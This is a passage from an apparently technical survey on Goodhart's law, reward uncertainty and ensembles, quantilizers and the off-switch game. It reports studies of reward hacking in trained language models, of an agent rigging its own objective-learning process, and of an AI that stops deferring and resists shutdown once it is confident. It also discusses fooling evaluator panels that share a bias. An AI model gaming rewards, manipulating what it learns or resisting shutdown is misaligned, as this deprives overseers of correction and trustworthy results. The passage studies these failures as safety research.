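Abram Demski doubts that averaging solves the problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that a weighted mixture of flawed objectives is itself a flawed objective, which may withstand more optimisation pressure but will still fail. The weights set the rate at which the AI trades one reading against another, but they don't guarantee any reading a share of the resources. He estimates that the true reading needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the AI gives it any consideration. If the true reading has a weight of 0.4 and two wrong readings have 0.3 each, a plan that is perfect for both wrong readings and worthless for the true one scores 0.6, and beats a plan that satisfies only the true one, which scores 0.4.

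This assumes all the readings use similar scales. In the beneficiary example, although "borderline cases do not count" has a weight of 0.9, the linear average still gives it nothing.

In the comments, Demski imagines an AI that thinks its objective is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. It could make an object that works as both, but if that object needs more material than either alone, the AI will do better to gamble everything on one of them. Armstrong replies that this happens only if true value is roughly proportional to resources. If value falls steeply whenever some key thing is missing, the AI will protect that thing even if it gives it a low weight. Demski accepts that extra assumptions about value would help, and Armstrong accepts that averaging may fail without them. Demski would rather assume that readings of the objective learned from the same evidence will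 agree about most plans, though he isn't sure this is enough.

### How pessimistic should the rule be?

The average and the worst case are two ends of one scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but must pay for every departure from the AI's beliefs. A number *β* sets how much the adversary pays. A plan whose reward *r* is uncertain then has the value

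−*β* log E[exp(−*r*/*β*)],

where E is the average under the AI's beliefs. When *β* is very large, the adversary can afford to change almost nothing and the formula gives the ordinary average. As *β* approaches zero, it gives the worst case. A common shortcut subtracts a penalty for variance from the average, and matches the formula exactly when the rewards follow a normal distribution.

For the beneficiary AI, the clear plan is worth 10 whatever *β* is, because both readings agree about it. The borderline plan depends heavily on *β*:

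| *β* | Borderline plan, exact formula | Borderline plan, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −160 |

The AI switches to the clear plan when *β* falls below about 117. The shortcut fails in the last entry, because the worst outcome under either reading is 0. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance penalty can give a score lower than any reading does. They still recommend it as the default when developers have only a few reward models, because a small sample gives little information about the rest of the distribution. They also report an earlier finding that the worst-case rule can do worse than the plain average when the reward models are too few or too alike.

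Someone still has to choose *β*. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, mainly for simplicity. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to choose such a setting, because the right amount of caution differs between situations and nobody can see the true objective. For example, if an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, the cautious action depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

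Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) argues for averaging rather than taking the minimum. He supposes that some variables are necessary, meaning that everything else becomes worthless if one of them falls below zero. If there are 10²⁴ candidates and only one is necessary, an average treats the loss of any candidate as a tiny risk, while a minimum treats it as certain to make everything else worthless. If one candidate is already below zero, an AI that maximises the minimum would sacrifice almost any other value for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong concludes that anyone with a good reason to prefer the minimum should build that reason into the readings and then average them.

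A reader's comment on the same post gives the best reason to use the worst case anyway. Suppose a driver must cross ground where an enemy has laid a known number of mines in places the driver can't predict. The enemy chose the positions to do the most harm, so the driver should plan for the worst likely arrangement and pick a route partly at random. The same reasoning applies to the beneficiary example if each borderline case might or might not count and the owner knows which do. An owner who gets the same price for both will probably offer the ones that don't count, and a weight of 0.1 per case will be too high for the cases the AI sees.

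### Softer optimisation

In separate work in 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined whether an AI should maximise at all when its beliefs may be wrong. The *AISC team report* starts from an AI with ideal beliefs, which include everything anyone knows about how the proxy might be wrong. Such an AI could discount each high score by the right amount, which is the aim of Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse.

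The right discount can be so large that the AI should avoid very high scores. In one of the team's examples, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and each action has its own level of measurement noise, usually small but occasionally large. An action that scores 0.4 probably has little noise and is probably good. An action that scores 3 must have an error of at least 2.5, so its noise level is almost certainly large and its score is almost no evidence of its value. The best choice is therefore an action with a moderately high score.

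Real systems have only an estimate of these ideal beliefs, so an AI that maximises expected value under that estimate is again maximising a proxy. The team showed this with a mixture of "safe" actions, whose scores track their true value, and "unsafe" ones, whose scores don't. When the estimate failed to separate the two groups, Goodhart's law applied again. Adding beliefs about the beliefs would only repeat the problem at a higher level.

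The alternative is soft optimisation, in which the AI deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from some top fraction of actions. Demski finds this attractive because an AI with more accurate knowledge of the objective can safely use a smaller fraction. The camp team had not finished testing whether soft optimisation beats maximising under flawed beliefs, so its report gives stronger evidence for the problem than for this solution.

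### Combined rewards in training

There is better evidence about what happens when developers train a model on several scores at once. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and a second that was easier to get. The second reward was for answers under 200 tokens in one setting and for negative numbers in the other, where only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the share of new problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

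| How the rewards were combined | Short answers, 4 billion parameters | Negative answers, 4 billion | Negative answers, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Second reward only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity were added with equal weight, the larger model learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't help, because the training method compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If none of the answers is correct, only the short ones get a reward, and after rescaling, a reward of 0.1 counts as much as a reward of 1. The lower weight therefore has no effect on the problems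 that are hardest for the model.

Taking the minimum of the two rewards also failed. It gives no credit for a short wrong answer, but it gives none for a long correct answer either, so the model probably had little reason to work through a problem when a quick guess sometimes earned full marks. The reward in the last row gave nothing for a wrong answer, half a point for a correct one, and a full point for a correct one with the second property. This kept nearly all of the accuracy and, in the short-answer setting, cut response length by 44%.

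These results carry over only in part, because correctness and brevity are two separate things the developers want, while the beneficiary AI faces two readings of one contested judgment. They do show that a rule that looks safe on paper can fail once a training method has rescaled it. They also suggest another rule, under which the beneficiary AI could give credit for borderline cases only in plans that help at least eight clear ones. That would limit the owner to 20 of the budget at any price and any weight. It works here because clear cases count under both readings. Li and colleagues note that their method needs one reward that deserves priority, and some disputes don't have one.

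### Asking first

The AI could also ask someone whether borderline cases count before it spends anything. Suppose the answer is always right. There is a 10% chance that the AI learns they count and helps 200 beneficiaries, and a 90% chance that it learns they don't and helps 10. On average it helps 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29, compared with 20 if it follows the linear average without asking. The answer is therefore worth up to 9 beneficiaries, so the AI could spend up to about 31 of the budget on asking without doing worse on average.

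*Value of Information* (2026) turns this calculation into a policy for AI agents. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its expected result, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. Less reliable answers are worth less. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the AI should still follow the answer, but it would help 23.4 beneficiaries on average, just 3.4 more than without asking.

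The value of asking also depends on the decision rule. An AI that uses the best-worst-case rule expects at least 10 beneficiaries without asking, and still 10 if it asks and gets the worst answer, so asking has no value under that rule. This seems a serious drawback, because the AI would never learn that its caution was unnecessary unless its designers gave it another reason to ask.

An AI can also learn by acting and then accepting a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares this option with asking first. The beneficiary AI could spend 10 on borderline cases and wait for people to object. If they reliably objected whenever the cases don't count, it would help 28.1 beneficiaries on average, nearly as many as if it had asked. This works only if the first step is small and somebody is watching. *When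 Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) stresses that human attention is also scarce. When many tasks share one person, a question about one task takes time from the others, so an agent may do better to search for the answer itself or do other work while it waits.

All these figures assume that the question has a factual answer. If the dispute is about values, the person the AI asks can only report a view. Suppose the AI asks a random person, and 10% of people think borderline cases count. The arithmetic still gives 29, but the AI has learned nothing about the cases, and chance has decided whose view controls the whole budget.

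## How can the uncertainty itself be wrong or be exploited?

These decision rules take the list of readings and their weights as given. But the list may lack the right reading, and anyone who benefits from a higher weight can try to raise it. An AI's measure of its own uncertainty is also a proxy, and it can fail on the options that a hard search finds.

### When the right reading is missing

An AI cannot learn that a reading is right if the AI initially gives it a weight of zero. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Armstrong's 2019 post. Suppose a kind of computation is terrible, but the designers' best guess gives it a value of 0, and they forget to include any doubt about that value. The AI is then certain that such computations are harmless. Wei Dai asked how the AI could ever deduce from people's behaviour that the designers were wrong.

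An AI that updates by Bayes' rule can never give weight to a reading of its objective that started with none. The rule multiplies a reading's earlier weight by how well the reading fits the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Suppose the beneficiary AI's list lacks the reading that altering a borderline case does as much harm as helping a clear case does good. If that reading had a weight of one in a million, six independent complaints, each ten times as likely if the reading is right, would raise it to about a half. If the weight starts at zero, no number of complaints will raise it. The AI that uses the linear average would then alter 200 borderline cases and expect a score of 20, when the true score would be −200. Moving a weight of slightly more than 0.05 from "borderline cases do not count" to the missing reading would have prevented this.

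Designers could sensibly reserve some weight for "something we haven't thought of", but an unspecified objective can't be used to score plans, so it doesn't affect their average scores. It can only be a reason to ask people or to hold back.

Armstrong thinks the AI would need a "maximal model" that includes every kind of uncertainty people have, and he suspects that some kinds would not fit into any model. He became more pessimistic after working out several ideas about human values. These should have brought his best guess closer to the truth, but he mainly learned from each one how much was still missing.

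Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested more practical steps. People could label examples with probabilities instead of yes or no. The AI could then ask about the examples whose labels would teach it most, and flag examples that people have probably mislabelled. Armstrong agreed that this could work but was more worried about unfamiliar situations, because designers may be overconfident about their instructions for handling those too.

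Adding more models of people to the list does not help if the AI favours whichever one predicts best, since that model may contain no intentions. Steiner, who raised this problem, compared it to the nearest unblocked strategy. He warned that relying on a single model is no safer, because an AI that maximises the values implied by the model may follow it "off a metaphorical cliff". He would instead score models on several criteria, including prediction, but he admitted that nobody has defined the others yet.

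### Moving the weights

Once a weight controls a budget, people have a reason to change it. Under the linear average, the beneficiary AI spends none of its budget on borderline cases if the reading "borderline cases count" has a weight of 4%, and all of it if the weight is 6%. Under the square-root rule, the same change in weight moves only about 2% of the budget.

Changing the weight can take little effort. Suppose the designers set it by surveying 1,000 people, of whom 40 think that borderline cases count. If the owner of those cases adds 11 fake respondents, the weight passes 5% and the linear average gives the owner the whole budget. The square-root rule makes this attack nearly worthless, but it helps less against a larger change, such as from 10% to 30%.

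The AI may also have a reason to influence the weight. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that learn their objective while acting. It calls a learning process *riggable* if, roughly, the agent's actions can change what it will conclude on average.

Suppose an inquiry will decide whether borderline cases count, and an honest one has a 4% chance of deciding that they do. With an honest inquiry, the AI expects to help 0.04 × 200 + 0.96 × 10 = 17.6 beneficiaries. If it can rig the inquiry for 10 of its budget of 100, it can spend the other 90 on borderline cases and score 180 by the objective it will have "learned". But spending 95 on borderline cases and 5 on clear ones would do better than rigging, whichever reading is right. That plan helps 190.5 beneficiaries if borderline cases count and 0.5 if they don't, while the rigged plan helps 180 and none. The paper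 warns of this behaviour, in which an agent accepts a guaranteed loss under every possible reward to push its learning in a favourable direction.

The paper favours a learning process that the agent cannot influence, because background facts about the world fully determine what the agent learns. For example, the AI could aim at what the inquiry would have decided if the AI had left it alone. This removes the incentive to influence the process, but it makes the objective harder to correct. According to the paper, a process that people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent". Scheduling a review of the weight helps people correct mistakes, but it therefore also gives the AI or the owner an opportunity to influence the weight.

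### Readings with enormous stakes

In a linear average, a reading's influence is its weight multiplied by the stakes under that reading. A reading that is ten times less plausible has the same influence if its stakes are ten times higher. But plausibility need not fall as stakes rise, and describing higher stakes takes no effort.

Suppose the owner persuades the designers to add a reading in which each borderline case matters as much as a billion clear ones. Helping 200 borderline cases would then be worth as much as helping 200 billion clear ones, so this reading determines how the whole budget is spent at any weight above about one in 20 billion. Few people could be confident that a strange moral view deserves less weight than that. Philosophers who work on decisions under uncertainty call this kind of domination *fanaticism*.

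Diminishing returns weaken the effect without removing it. If the new reading has a weight of one in a million, the linear average gives the whole budget to the borderline cases, while the square-root rule gives them about 2% of it. At a weight of one in a thousand, the square-root rule would also give them nearly all of it. Rescaling each reading so that its best plan scores 1 stops the new reading from dominating, because no reading can then contribute more than its weight. But as with the original two readings, rescaling also discards real information about how much is at stake.

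The best-worst-case rule is more vulnerable than averaging to anyone who can add a reading to the list, because it ignores weights. Suppose the owner adds a reading in which borderline cases count and helping a clear case does a thousand times as much harm as helping a borderline case does good. To limit the harm possible under that reading, the AI's best plan under the rule is to spend about 2 on clear cases and 98 on borderline ones, however small the new reading's weight. Designers who use this rule therefore need to be strict about which readings they admit, while designers who use an average can admit more but need to watch the weights and the stakes.

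### Groups of reward models

Developers of language models rarely have a list of readings with weights, so they often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat the differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The following table uses invented scores to show how each method treats answers whose true quality is 2, 1 and 1.

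| True quality | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average wrongly favours the second answer because one model scores it far too high. The two cautious rules avoid this error, but all three rules wrongly favour the third answer.

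Coste and colleagues used the same kind of set-up as Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true objective and labelled pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from those labels. Human raters often disagree, so the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in half of the experiments. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds.

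They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives the highest gain as 70%). Neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the reference policy. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores for the policy's answers grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy maximised the average score, but to only about 1.2 times when the policy was penalised for variance. The policy that maximised the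 average had evidently moved towards answers that some of the models overrated.

These results are good evidence that ensembles protect against errors that differ between reward models. However, the labels in this set-up came from the same model that later served as the true objective, with random errors added. Human labels can be wrong in a consistent direction, and every reward model trained on them may learn the same error.

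Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from people and a more diverse set of reward models. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models made from different language models, and the other combined five made from the same one.

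The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. This suggests that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to which errors an optimiser will find.

The more diverse ensembles did better. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged the selected summary against one from the unoptimised policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Using the ensemble's lowest score generally worked worse than the alternatives, and using the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

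Yet all the ensembles shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such exploits:

- When they trained for helpfulness, about half of the answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- When they trained for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the source that were twice as long.
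- When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became much shorter.
- The summaries trained for accuracy also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The members of each ensemble agreed that these changes were improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this happens because ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between answers people prefer and answers they reject, where different models tend to disagree about hard cases. Ensembles measure it less well far from the training data, where all the models may extend the same pattern in the same wrong way. Optimisation moves the policy's answers away from the boundary and into that region.

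The researchers also found signs that a judge can share the ensemble's errors. Google's PaLM 2, a judge not trained on the same preference data, detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did.

### Errors that disagreement cannot detect

Later work has made the limit precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, assume that each of *J* judges has errors with variance *σ*² and that any two judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average score is then

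*σ*²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*).

If each judge's error has variance *σ*², the average of five independent judges has an error variance of 0.2*σ*². If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that variance rises to 0.6*σ*², and adding more judges can never bring it below 0.5*σ*². The expected disagreement between *J* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* is *σ*²(1 − *ρ*)(*J* − 1)/*J*, which shrinks as the correlation grows. Judges who share more of their errors therefore appear more certain even though their average is less reliable.

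Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give an answer a score of 8. The scores would be the same whether the answer's true quality was 8 and the judges made no error, or its true quality was 3 and they all overrated it by 5.

Search then exploits the error that remains after the judges' scores are averaged. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the judges have no upward bias common to all answers, picking the highest-scoring of *K* answers overstates quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, where *v* is the variance of the error in the average score. For 1,000 answers and judges whose errors each have a standard deviation of *σ* = 1, the limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.7 for five independent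 judges. With a correlation of 0.5, adding more judges cannot lower the limit below 2.6.

Real judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and estimated that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although this was the right label for only 16.5% of items. An adversary could exploit this shared bias to fool the panel.

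Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked exactly. A small language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the judges' scores determined which one to keep. The 32 included a correct answer for about 37% of the problems, but the plain average selected one for only 10%. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty each selected one for 10.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, and no other rule clearly beat the plain average. Compared with a single judge, the five together overstated quality much less and selected correct answers slightly more often. The language model was so weak that the results may not apply to better ones.

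Several recent methods still treat measured uncertainty as a guide to error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists ensembles, penalties for uncertain rewards and language models that report their own confidence, and builds uncertainty from ensembles or prompts into training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's score when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees about it or when human annotators do. It assumes that some function of this uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. That assumption fails for any of the five exploits Eisenstein and colleagues found where every model and most annotators make the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes from theory that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, optimisation converges on the policy that best fits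 it.

Wahi adds that even a well-calibrated judge can fail under optimisation. If one answer in 10,000 fools the judge, this will hardly affect the results of a test on ordinary answers, but an optimiser may produce mostly answers that fool it.

The best remedy is independent evidence from outside the panel. A single outside measure of quality is not enough, because Afrin and Shihab show that noise in it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. They propose using two outside measures of different kinds, such as an exact check and a separate judge, whose errors are unrelated. When they tried to turn this into a guarantee for the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed. Open-ended prompts pose a more basic difficulty, because two separate judges they considered as outside measures tended to rank the answers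 in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.21, compared with 0.42 on mathematics problems.

This limits how much an ensemble can help with a contested judgment. If five reward models all treat a case that scores 0.51 as a full beneficiary, they may agree only because they learned from annotators who used the same cut-off, and no exact check can show whether the models are right.

### What caution costs

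Cautious rules lose value whenever the dismissed reading is correct. In the beneficiary example, the worst-case rule helps 10 beneficiaries instead of 200 if borderline cases do count. The table shows how many beneficiaries the AI would help under three rules, with a weight of 0.1 on the reading that borderline cases count.

| Rule | If borderline cases count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 200 | 0 |
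| Average, with value as a square root | 38 | 8.5 |
| Best worst case | 10 | 10 |

Compared with the linear average, the worst-case rule helps 190 fewer beneficiaries if borderline cases count and 10 more if they don't. If the probability that they count is really 0.1, the worst-case rule helps 10 fewer on average. It is worthwhile only if the true probability is below 0.05 or if somebody has manipulated the weight. The square root also forgoes 162 of the possible 200 beneficiaries if borderline cases count.

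Wei Dai also argued that, because an AI with a permanently fuzzy objective wastes resources, people would need to be able to shut it down before it used up too much. Its safety would then depend mostly on their ability to shut it down. Without that ability, the AI might even hinder people from working out what they really value, because their clearer values would differ from its fuzzy ones and they would want to change the AI.

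Armstrong answered that designers can treat a fuzzy objective as a fallback. They should try other ways to pin down human values at the same time, and accept the known loss only once progress on those has stopped and some fuzziness remains. He also said that the approach is meant to stop an AI from maximising something narrow, with enough uncertainty that the possibilities include a decent objective, and that he had not designed it to make the AI accept correction.

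This is a reasonable defence of caution about disastrous errors, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's second point, because nothing in a fuzzy objective makes an AI let people replace it.

### An AI that has learned all it can

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty would give an AI that motive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

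Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working, because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

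This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by acting without her. At 60% confidence, waiting would still be worth 5.5, more than acting, so uncertainty gave the robot a reason to leave the switch alone even though she makes mistakes. Acting without the person isn't always a fault, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car should not offer its off switch to a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

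The objection called *fully updated deference* is that if an AI defers to people only because they know something it doesn't, it will do even better by learning what they know and then acting alone. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute between two research groups, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour. People try to shut it down, and point out that it doesn't know which colour they prefer. It asks them, learns that the answer is red, and has no more reason to defer to them.

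The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, defended assistance games in reply. He argued that an AI would be certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If it started by giving some probability to a wide range of objectives, it would keep acting cautiously, asking permission and learning. He added that the list wouldn't have to contain people's exact values. If it contained an objective that was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

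Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop deferring, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, and that it may foresee that point and resist shutdown long before. He also thinks that every rule anyone can currently state for learning human values would lead the AI to an average far from those values. Astral Codex Ten identifies the main question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. This is the problem of the missing reading again. Russell's reply works if a close enough reading is on the list and the AI can learn to favour it. Otherwise, more learning only makes the AI more confident in the wrong readings. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also leaves open how its results depend on the robot's starting belief.

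Uncertainty also fails to preserve deference when evidence can never resolve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward will treat its average reward as the true one. If the weight of 0.1 on "borderline cases count" is a permanent share of influence, an AI that uses the linear average treats each borderline case as a tenth of a beneficiary. It has no reason to wait for permission, and if people later want to change the weight to 0.02, it will judge the new weight to be worse.

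Designers may therefore need to give the AI a separate reason to accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown instruction as a separate part of each choice in an assistance game. It requires preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else to be independent of each other. An AI built this way would presumably keep its reason to obey as it learned more.

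### Failures outside the readings

Armstrong claimed that if designers account for all their uncertainty properly, no Goodhart problem remains. Manheim objected that the proposal covers only one class of Goodhart failure, though an important one. It deals with designers misdescribing what they want, which is close to the regressional and extremal cases, but not with causal mistakes or adversaries.

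He was also unsure how the remedies would fit together. One way to avoid extremal failures is to keep the AI away from unfamiliar and ambiguous situations, but Armstrong wants the AI to work out what people would value in those situations. Manheim thought designers could partly reconcile the two approaches by limiting how far the system may stray from what they specified and how much it may infer without an outside check.

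Correct uncertainty about who counts as a beneficiary is not enough to protect an AI against an adversary. Suppose the AI has the right readings with the right weights, and decides to help only clear cases. The owner of the borderline cases can still forge the records so that they appear clear. Every reading would then count them as beneficiaries, because although the readings disagree about who is a beneficiary, they all rely on the same records.

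## What other design choices leave fewer openings?

An owner who forges records defeats every reading of "beneficiary", so designers need defences that don't depend on its definition. They can limit how hard the AI optimises, build the objective from fewer arbitrary parts, make the scoring harder to predict, or check the results against evidence not used in the score.

### Optimising less hard

A quantilizer picks at random from the best few of the actions it might ordinarily have taken. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI, where she worked, announced it with the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

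A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans that human planners would write. It ranks these plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one of them in proportion to how common each is. A plan that planners write with probability *p* is therefore chosen with probability at most *p*/*q*. If harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, or 100 times when *q* = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful or why the proxy overrates them.

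Suppose planners write a plan with 200 borderline cases 0.01% of the time, a plan that helps ten clear cases 0.99% of the time, and plans that help six clear cases the other 99% of the time. If a borderline case is worth a hundredth of a clear one, the plan with 200 borderline cases is worth as much as helping two clear cases.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of the borderline plan | Average true value |
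|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.01% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 2.0 |

The best of these fractions is 0.01, but the designers could work that out only if they knew how common the trick was. The designers also give up any plan better than the ones people already write.

The limit on each plan's probability is stricter than a penalty on average drift, which can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, a policy made a one-in-a-trillion output ten million times as likely while barely increasing its KL divergence. A quantilizer could raise the probability that much only if *q* were one in ten million or less.

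The bound is less reassuring when ordinary behaviour already carries a small risk of disaster. With *q* = 0.01, a one-in-a-million risk could become one in 10,000. The factors also multiply if the AI quantilizes each step separately. Ten steps at *q* = 0.01 allow a factor of 10²⁰, which makes the bound useless, so the AI has to choose among whole plans instead. A quantilizer also gives little protection against an outsider. If the owner of the borderline cases floods the market until 1% of ordinary plans consist of them, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose only those plans.

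Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from geometry. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The possible visit frequencies form a region with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that region. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. But once the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

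The designers supply an upper bound *θ* on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the policy is moving in a direction so far from the proxy's that some true reward within *θ* of the proxy could start to fall. This happens when the proxy rises, per unit of movement, at less than sin *θ* times its greatest possible rate. The threshold is half the greatest rate for a bound of 30 degrees, and about 17% of it for 10 degrees.

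The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs in small simulated environments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it stops when any true reward within the bound could fall, although most would still be rising. If the designers set *θ* too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

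Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who define reward hacking by comparing a policy with a reference policy, also use visit frequencies. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state. One unusual choice by a driver, such as stopping on a ramp, may barely change that measure but lead to completely different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the difference between the two policies' visit frequencies, measured by the chi-squared divergence *χ*². This is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared proportional change in how often each state and action occurs.

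This penalty comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the reference policy, and measure each in its own standard deviations there. If a new policy raises the proxy by *g*, the true reward rises by at least

(*g* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)) / *r*.

With *r* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and *χ*² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With *χ*² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The policy that exploited the one-in-a-trillion output has a *χ*² of about 100, so this penalty would detect the change. (The guarantee requires rewards with finite variance, which the reward in that example lacked.) Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in realistic tests. However, the AI must stay close to a reference policy that may be mediocre. Karwowski and colleagues add that estimating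 visit frequencies in large environments can take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

Neth considers a simpler policy that needs no angle or correlation, which is to stop optimising when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. He finds this plausible for public policy and for AI, but has doubts. People may not be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, since it depends on things they can't measure. The damage may appear only after a delay. A natural disaster or an adversary could cause a decline even while the optimisation was helping. An AI may also not let anyone switch it off.

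Neth is more sceptical of a method by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that keeps changing the proxy. At each moment, their proxy includes the features whose improvement would add the most and the least true utility per unit of resources, while all other features stay fixed. Under their Compactness condition, this leads to the best feasible state. But the designers would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth still accepts that replacing a proxy in time can prevent some failures.

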